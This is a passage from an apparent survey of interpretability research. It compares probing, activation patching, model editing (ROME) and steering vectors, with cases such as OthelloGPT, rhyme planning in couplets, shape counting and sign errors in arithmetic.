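Setting components to zero traced the estimate to the MLP blocks in layers 4 and 5 and one attention head in layer 5. The steering test used lists of moves that fit both games. Of the probability on next moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the three components raised this share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

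The least understood part of OthelloGPT is how it updates the board after each move. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, but those circuits don't follow short rules, so the trees can't capture them. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 lack a good description, and the search did not cover groups of neurons or attention heads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that the model combines its board with unreliable shortcuts, so even a complete account of the board would explain only part of its predictions.

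The finding that transformers learn the board also holds for other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### The coming rhyme at a line break

Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a language model might complete the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could work out the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line, or prepare it before writing that line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families for early preparation at the line break between the lines.

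Linear probes were first trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the probe at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, it also did better than a probe at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. This gap, measured at the layer where it was largest, rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the other two families, there was no clear gap in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

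These scores don't show that a model has already chosen a word. The line break comes after "fright", so its activation may simply contain the sound of that word. A probe could learn that couplets with this sound often end in "night" and use the sound to predict the later word.

Ma and Rui then patched the activations. They ran each model on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching every layer at one position. Each figure comes from five pairs of lines and 20 samples per pair.

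| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the line break. At the best single layer, layer 33 of 62, the patch produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%), with rates for individual pairs ranging from 40% to 90%. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe also predicted the rhyme more accurately from the line break than from the next token, but patching the line break never changed the rhyme.

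In the other models, the line break most likely attends to the last word and copies information that later tokens never use. Self-repair at later layers can't explain the low figures, because Ma and Rui patched all the layers at once. They also found that patching the last word of the first line in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B stayed effective at every layer. If later tokens got the rhyme from the line break, a patch at the last word should stop working once the information had moved to the line break. This happened in Gemma-3-27B, where the effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30 as the effect at the line break rose.

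The line break could still hold a backup copy of the rhyme in the other models. A model might not use that copy while the last word is intact, just as changing one input of an OR gate has no effect when the other input is on. To test this, a researcher could remove the rhyme from the last word after the model has copied it to the line break, and check whether the model can still rhyme.

Ma and Rui also looked for the heads that move information about the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word and patched the top ones together. Patching one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but patching five, in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. With path patching, which isolates the route from the last word through these heads, the figure was 57%, or about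 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at layer 33. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of lines, and other rhymes might depend on other heads.

### When a prepared rhyme counts as a plan

A model can carry a rhyme forward without planning the line that leads to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that

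1. causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write words before it that make it fit (backward planning).

Their example is a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and without this representation it might not produce the name. That would satisfy the first condition. But "is" would be the obvious next word even if the model didn't know the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't cause the model to write "is".

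Qwen3-14B meets both conditions on a simpler task. The model has to write "an" before "accountant" to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs, which trace how features found by transcoders affect an output, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. When they set features like these to zero, the model became less likely to write "an" in cases it had previously gotten right. Smaller models often wrote "a" incorrectly, and strengthening the same kind of feature improved their answers.

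For couplets, the evidence supported only the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for correct rhymes without intervention. The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line.

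To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the changed second lines, then had the model finish each line while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often either way, so the changed words had not made that rhyme a better fit. According to their attribution graphs, the larger models usually start the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line when the second is nearly over. This is consistent with Ma and Rui's finding that the Qwen models depend on the last word of the first line throughout.

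The strongest example of backward planning in a couplet comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues describe in *What's the Plan?* (2026). Given a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It dropped the comparison with an animal as well as the word "rabbit", which suggests that the planned word had shaped the words before it. But Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment.

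They report backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, including models with only about 1 billion parameters. In one test, they gave a model the second line of a couplet it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already favoured that rhyme.

This test could give a positive result without planning. First lines that end in "night" may tend to be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject would favour words such as "light" even if the model had not prepared a rhyme. Maar and colleagues also steered models towards a different rhyme from the same first line, which controls for the line's subject. The words before the rhyme changed, and Hanna and Ameisen saw such changes too. The two groups disagree about whether the changed words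 make the new rhyme more likely, and they measured this differently.

Ma and Rui's patches show that Gemma-3-27B uses information at the line break to choose its rhyme. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, so their experiment does not test backward planning. The patch also replaced the whole activation, which may have carried the sound of "fear" rather than a choice of a particular rhyming word.

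### Counting shapes in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of disagreement between probing and patching in a single model. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

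In one pair of images, the first contains shapes A and B and the second contains only A. Patching the token for B from the first image into the second changes the answer from one to two, but only in the early layers. This is unsurprising, because the patch adds a shape to the image. Patching the token for A in the middle layers also changes the answer to two, even though both images contain A. By then, the token for A must contain some information about the rest of the image.

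Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from one token at a time. The table compares the results.

| Token | Middle layers, probe | Middle layers, patch | Last layers, probe | Last layers, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Poor | Changes the answer | Above 90% | No effect |
| CLS | Above 90% | No effect | High | Changes the answer |

Part of this pattern is what we would expect if later layers outweigh earlier ones. Suppose the evidence at CLS is a single number, positive for "two" and negative for "one" (the numbers here are invented). In the middle layers, it is +1 for the image with two shapes and −1 for the image with one. Later attention heads read the shape tokens and add +4 or −4, so the final values are +5 and −5. Now patch from the two-shape image into the one-shape image:

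- Patching CLS in the middle layers gives 1 − 4 = −3, so the answer is still "one".
- Patching the shape token in the middle layers gives −1 + 4 = 3, so the answer becomes "two".
- Patching CLS at the end gives 5, so the answer becomes "two".
- Patching the shape token at the end leaves −5, because the heads have already read it.

A probe on CLS in the middle layers would still separate +1 from −1 perfectly, but the count there has too little influence on the final answer for a patch to change the answer. Patching the last shape tokens after the final attention step can't affect the answer either, however well a probe can decode them, because information can no longer travel from them to CLS. Similarly, Jiang's probes decoded bracket depth best at a different layer from the one where deletion did the most damage.

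Poor probe accuracy at the middle shape tokens needs another explanation. The probe had to distinguish ten possible counts, whereas the patch only had to change "one" to "two". A token that encoded only the presence of other shapes could therefore be enough for the patch to work, but not for the probe to identify the count. Some of the results with more shapes fit this explanation: when Huang and Chang patched one shape token from an image with three or four shapes into an image with only that shape, the answer rose to two but never to the full count. Patching several tokens gave less regular results, so the tokens probably don't follow such a simple rule. A probe that only had to distinguish one shape from two would be a fairer comparison with the patch.

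Small training sets may also have lowered the probe scores. Huang and Chang had about 750 training images, and the activations have 768 dimensions. But the same amount of data gave over 90% accuracy in the last layers, so the count must at least be harder to extract from the middle layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention gradually moves the count from the shape tokens to CLS, but they call this account preliminary. They did not patch the individual heads that would have to move the count. The study covers one trained model, 1,000 artificial images and 20 pairs for patching, so it shows that these disagreements can occur but not how common they are.

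### Readable and used

In the table below, "readable" means decodable by a probe, and "used" means that changing the activation changes the output in the expected way.

| Readable | Used | Example | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The board in OthelloGPT | Edit only the probe's direction and check that the output changes as predicted. Then look for the components that write the property and those that read it. |
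| Yes | No | The rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B | Look for another copy at other positions and change both together. Patch later layers too, in case the model has not used the information yet. |
| No | Yes | Shape tokens in the middle layers of the counting model | Try a nonlinear probe, more data or different labels. Use several source inputs to find out what the patch carries. |
| No | No | The CLS token in the early layers of the counting model | Check that the two runs differ at this place, then try other layers and positions before concluding that the model lacks the property. |

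## Editing and steering at a located site

Researchers often locate a capability because they want to change it, for example to correct a factual error or make a model more truthful. They can edit the model by permanently changing its weights, or steer it by adding a vector to its activations during a run, as in the experiments on Othello boards. They have usually intervened where a probe or patching experiment located the capability. Several studies have tested whether this is the right place to intervene and often found that it is not.

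### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known attempt to edit a located site is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations in the last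 layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

To check the role of the MLP blocks, they restored a clean activation but held the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. (As the patching experiments with the Eiffel Tower showed, the peak stands out much less when the researcher substitutes another landmark instead of adding noise.)

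They then tried to rewrite facts at that site with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ for the Space Needle is the block's hidden activation at the last token of the name, averaged over several contexts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix:

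$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $kk^{\top}$ over keys from ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the block now returns the new fact. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. Including $C$ minimizes these unwanted changes over the sampled text.

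On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this result is weak evidence about the site. ROME's edits also worked on rephrased prompts and didn't change answers about other subjects, which is better evidence because the competing methods did worse on one or the other.

### Whether tracing predicts which edits work

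Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from an average over many facts, and conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at nine different layers in turn, for example to make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Their score for an edit was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

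$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

In GPT-J, the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how easily the fact can be rewritten there, although it should if tracing finds the right place to edit. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

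ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing explained nearly as little with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give it when the subject was noisy. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing helped most clearly with the noisy subject, where the edit has the same input and target as tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

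Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. For example, an MLP block can learn to write "Sweden" even if it normally contributes nothing to the original answer, "Spain". They consider this only a hypothesis, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where the new information enters.

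On this view, tracing finds the activations that carry a fact in a normal run, whereas an editor needs to know which weights can override that fact. Tracing did help with the coarser choice of token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

### Equally good edits at random heads

A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact if edits can also work where the fact is not stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They began with a 2023 method from Kenneth Li and colleagues, which trains a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

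Steering the selected heads improved the model's answers more than steering random sets of 16 heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by evading every question. These results at first seemed to confirm the location, but the comparison favoured the selected heads because the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations. A head with a poor probe may also get a poorly estimated direction.

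Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Let $r$ be the residual stream after a layer, $o$ the outputs of all its heads joined into one vector, and $W_h$ the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. For a set of heads $S$, the edit is

$$r' = r + (a^{\top}o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Training fits $a$, which sets the strength of the edit on each input, and the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds. The training data were pairs of true and false answers to the same questions.

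Applying these edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. It also worked about as well on the same random sets of heads that had failed before, so success at the selected heads is not strong evidence of location. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

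The edits were less local than the number of heads suggests. A "single-head" edit writes through one head, but $a$ can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Training may also have taught the model a new behaviour instead of adjusting one it already had, much as a powerful probe can learn its own task. For both reasons, a successful edit doesn't identify where the model originally computed truthfulness. To use an edit as evidence of a location, a researcher would at least have to show that equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere.

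### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers also use probes to choose a layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. The researchers collected 375 samples that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness, and trained linear probes to recognise the emotion. For Qwen, probes trained on audio or images and tested on text did best at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers.

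To get a steering direction $v$ for a layer, they subtracted the mean activation for neutral samples from the mean for one emotion, and removed the two directions in which all the samples varied most. They then added the direction in proportion to the size of the activation:

$$h' = h + 0.12\,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

Qwen continued 30 neutral prompts with and without steering, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each text expressed joy. The table gives the average change in this probability, with 95% confidence intervals.

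| Layers steered | Joy direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 27, the best for the probe | +0.02 (−0.08 to 0.13) | +0.02 |
| 18 | +0.15 (0.00 to 0.31) | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 (0.39 to 0.69) | −0.10 |

Steering at layer 27, where the probe performed best, had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Steering the four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect, but that ratio exaggerates the importance of the layer because it compares four full-strength interventions with one. It is also imprecise, since the effect at layer 27 could be zero. With one layer in each case, the ratio is about 7. A larger test that steered every layer separately again found the strongest effect on joy at layer 18 (+0.19) and almost none in the last three layers, so the best layer for probing does differ from the best layer for steering in this model.

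Wang and colleagues explain this result with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation to see which words it already makes likely. The word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 at layer 23. They argue that steering works best before layer 23, when the model represents the emotion but has not yet turned it into a choice of words. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layers can act on the change.

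They then compared the layers in all three models, combining the effects for several emotions.

| Model | Number of layers | Best for the probe | Best for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best steering layer was in the middle or somewhat later in every model, while the best probe layer varied widely. But probe accuracy and steering strength were moderately correlated in all three, so the probe's curve was of some use. In Qwen, the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best steering layer. Choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy, instead of the exact peak, would have come much closer to that layer. The result for MiniCPM is also doubtful, because steering four of its layers together had no clear effect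 on joy (+0.02).

Whether steering works depends on the direction as well as the layer. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its ratings of the emotions in short stories. Steering along the probe's weights at one of the layers where the probe performed best did not change the ratings. Probes showed that the effect appeared at the steered layer but faded within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair. Steering several neighbouring layers together made the effect last to the output. Steering along the difference between mean activations worked at a single layer, so the choice of layer alone does not explain the failure.

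### Sign errors in mathematics

The same problem can arise when researchers locate a behaviour without a probe. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied calculations that go wrong because the model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant as 323 rather than 83 because it wrote "−" instead of "+" halfway through, although the rest of its work was correct. The study covered five models and two tasks, determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts.

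To find where a model determines the sign, Agarwal and colleagues gave it its own solution up to the token before the error. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the difference between the logit of the sign the model had written and that of the opposite sign. This difference was largest in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. They then calculated how much each MLP block directly added to the difference, and this identified a few late layers in most models.

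Next they computed a direction for "minus" and subtracted it at the selected layers. The table shows how often subtracting it at the greatest strength flipped a minus sign in a faulty solution. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped the sign in 1 of 923 cases.

| Model | Determinant errors with the largest lead in the last quarter | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration |
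|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Steering therefore had considerable success in four of the five models but generally failed in Phi-4. The lead there was unusually large, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, and about 15 layers contributed to it. Averaging out the 15 MLP blocks that contributed most reduced the lead by only 1.3 logits. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each case, they flipped only about half of the signs.

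The study calls Phi-4 the best-localised model, but its measure of location is coarse and records only whether the lead peaks in the last quarter of the network. Judged by whether a few components produce the lead, Phi-4 was the least localised of the five models. The study is good evidence that knowing roughly where in the network a decision is made doesn't show how easy it is to change, but weaker evidence about circuits with few components.

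Other models also showed redundancy, in that removing the sign direction from any one layer usually did little. Removing it from five selected layers together lowered the lead by 4.3 logits in Llama on determinants and by 2.5 in Qwen, more than removing it from any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Mistral, removing it from the selected layers had almost no effect, but subtracting a larger amount of it flipped many signs. A set of layers can therefore be a good place to steer even if the model doesn't depend on what those layers normally contribute.

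Qwen also had layers with opposing effects. Layers 75 and 78 pushed towards "minus" whichever sign the model was writing, while layer 77 countered that push, most strongly when the model was writing "plus". Errors occurred when nothing countered the push towards "minus". Steering changed layers 75 and 78 but not layer 77, which may help explain why it flipped only some of the signs.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers which always push towards one sign are easier to steer than layers which amplify whichever sign the model is already set to produce. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's main layer was a clear amplifier and Llama had the highest flip rate on integration. Steering also didn't specifically correct mistakes. The same steering strength that flipped Llama's wrong minus signs also changed 95% of its correct ones on determinants, so the direction represented "minus"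 rather than "error".

### Predicting where steering will work

A trained probe may be the wrong tool for choosing where to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) instead used the logit lens and measured how often it ranked the right next token first at each layer. The tests covered up to 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia. Billa steered along the difference between the mean activations for the two answers and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a concept's best logit-lens accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect.

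The logit lens was also useful for choosing layers to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where the lens was most accurate worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer for four of five broader tasks. A trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so its accuracy hardly distinguished the layers. For continuing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

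Billa explains the difference by what happens to the added vector. Let $C$ be the final normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix. If $C$ is roughly linear, adding a direction $d$ changes the logits by about $C(d)$:

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering should therefore work if $C(d)$ favours the target token. In an invented example, an activation has two coordinates, and the unembedding matrix uses only the first, which it turns into the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Let $y$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. If an early layer stores $(0, y)$, a probe can read the subject's number perfectly, but adding $(0, 2)$ has no direct effect on the logits. If a late layer stores $(y, y)$, the probe is no more accurate, but adding $(2, 2)$ raises the logit difference by 2. The logit lens can tell these layers apart because it uses the model's own output matrix,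 whereas a trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples.

This explanation leaves out what later layers do with the added vector. In the example, a later layer might copy the second coordinate into the first, and steering the early layer would then work. The argument is therefore most convincing for layers near the output.

Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens can't read at all and that steering can't change. Among concepts with a best accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. The relationship also failed for some individual concepts. For example, the logit lens could partly read whether a number was odd or even, but steering had almost no effect because the direction did not point towards the word "odd".

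Billa got the best results on Gemma at layers 22 to 24 of 26, while Wang and colleagues found that steering emotion worked best in earlier layers. The two studies measured different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of a single next token, which a late change can raise directly, whereas a change in the tone of a whole passage may need more layers to take effect. An answer that can be read from a model's activations can also be hard to change, as with Phi-4, where the logit lens showed a very large lead for the sign.

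Trying a weak dose first is a more direct way to predict the effect of steering. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested this on 3,000 questions about facts and reasoning with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and on 500 of them with two further models. They wanted to predict which directions would move the model towards or away from an answer without harming its answers to related or general questions. In the smaller test on Qwen, a classifier given the model's initial preferences, the type of question and the steering method had an AUROC of 0.67. Adding measurements of location, such as how well the activations separated right from wrong answers, left the AUROC at 0.67. Adding the model's response to a weak dose raised it to 0.78, even though the classifier was predicting the effects of doses at least two and a half times as strong.

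The trial dose was even more useful for predicting damage to related answers, where it raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.84. But steering rarely succeeded in this study. In the larger test, the best kind of direction produced the intended change for 13.1% of questions, compared with 9.5% for a random one. That change was a shift in the model's preference between two given answers, and Jing and colleagues could not reliably correct wrong answers when the model wrote freely. Their measurements only weakly predicted the success of ROME edits, so a place that responds well to steering may still be a poor place to change the weights.
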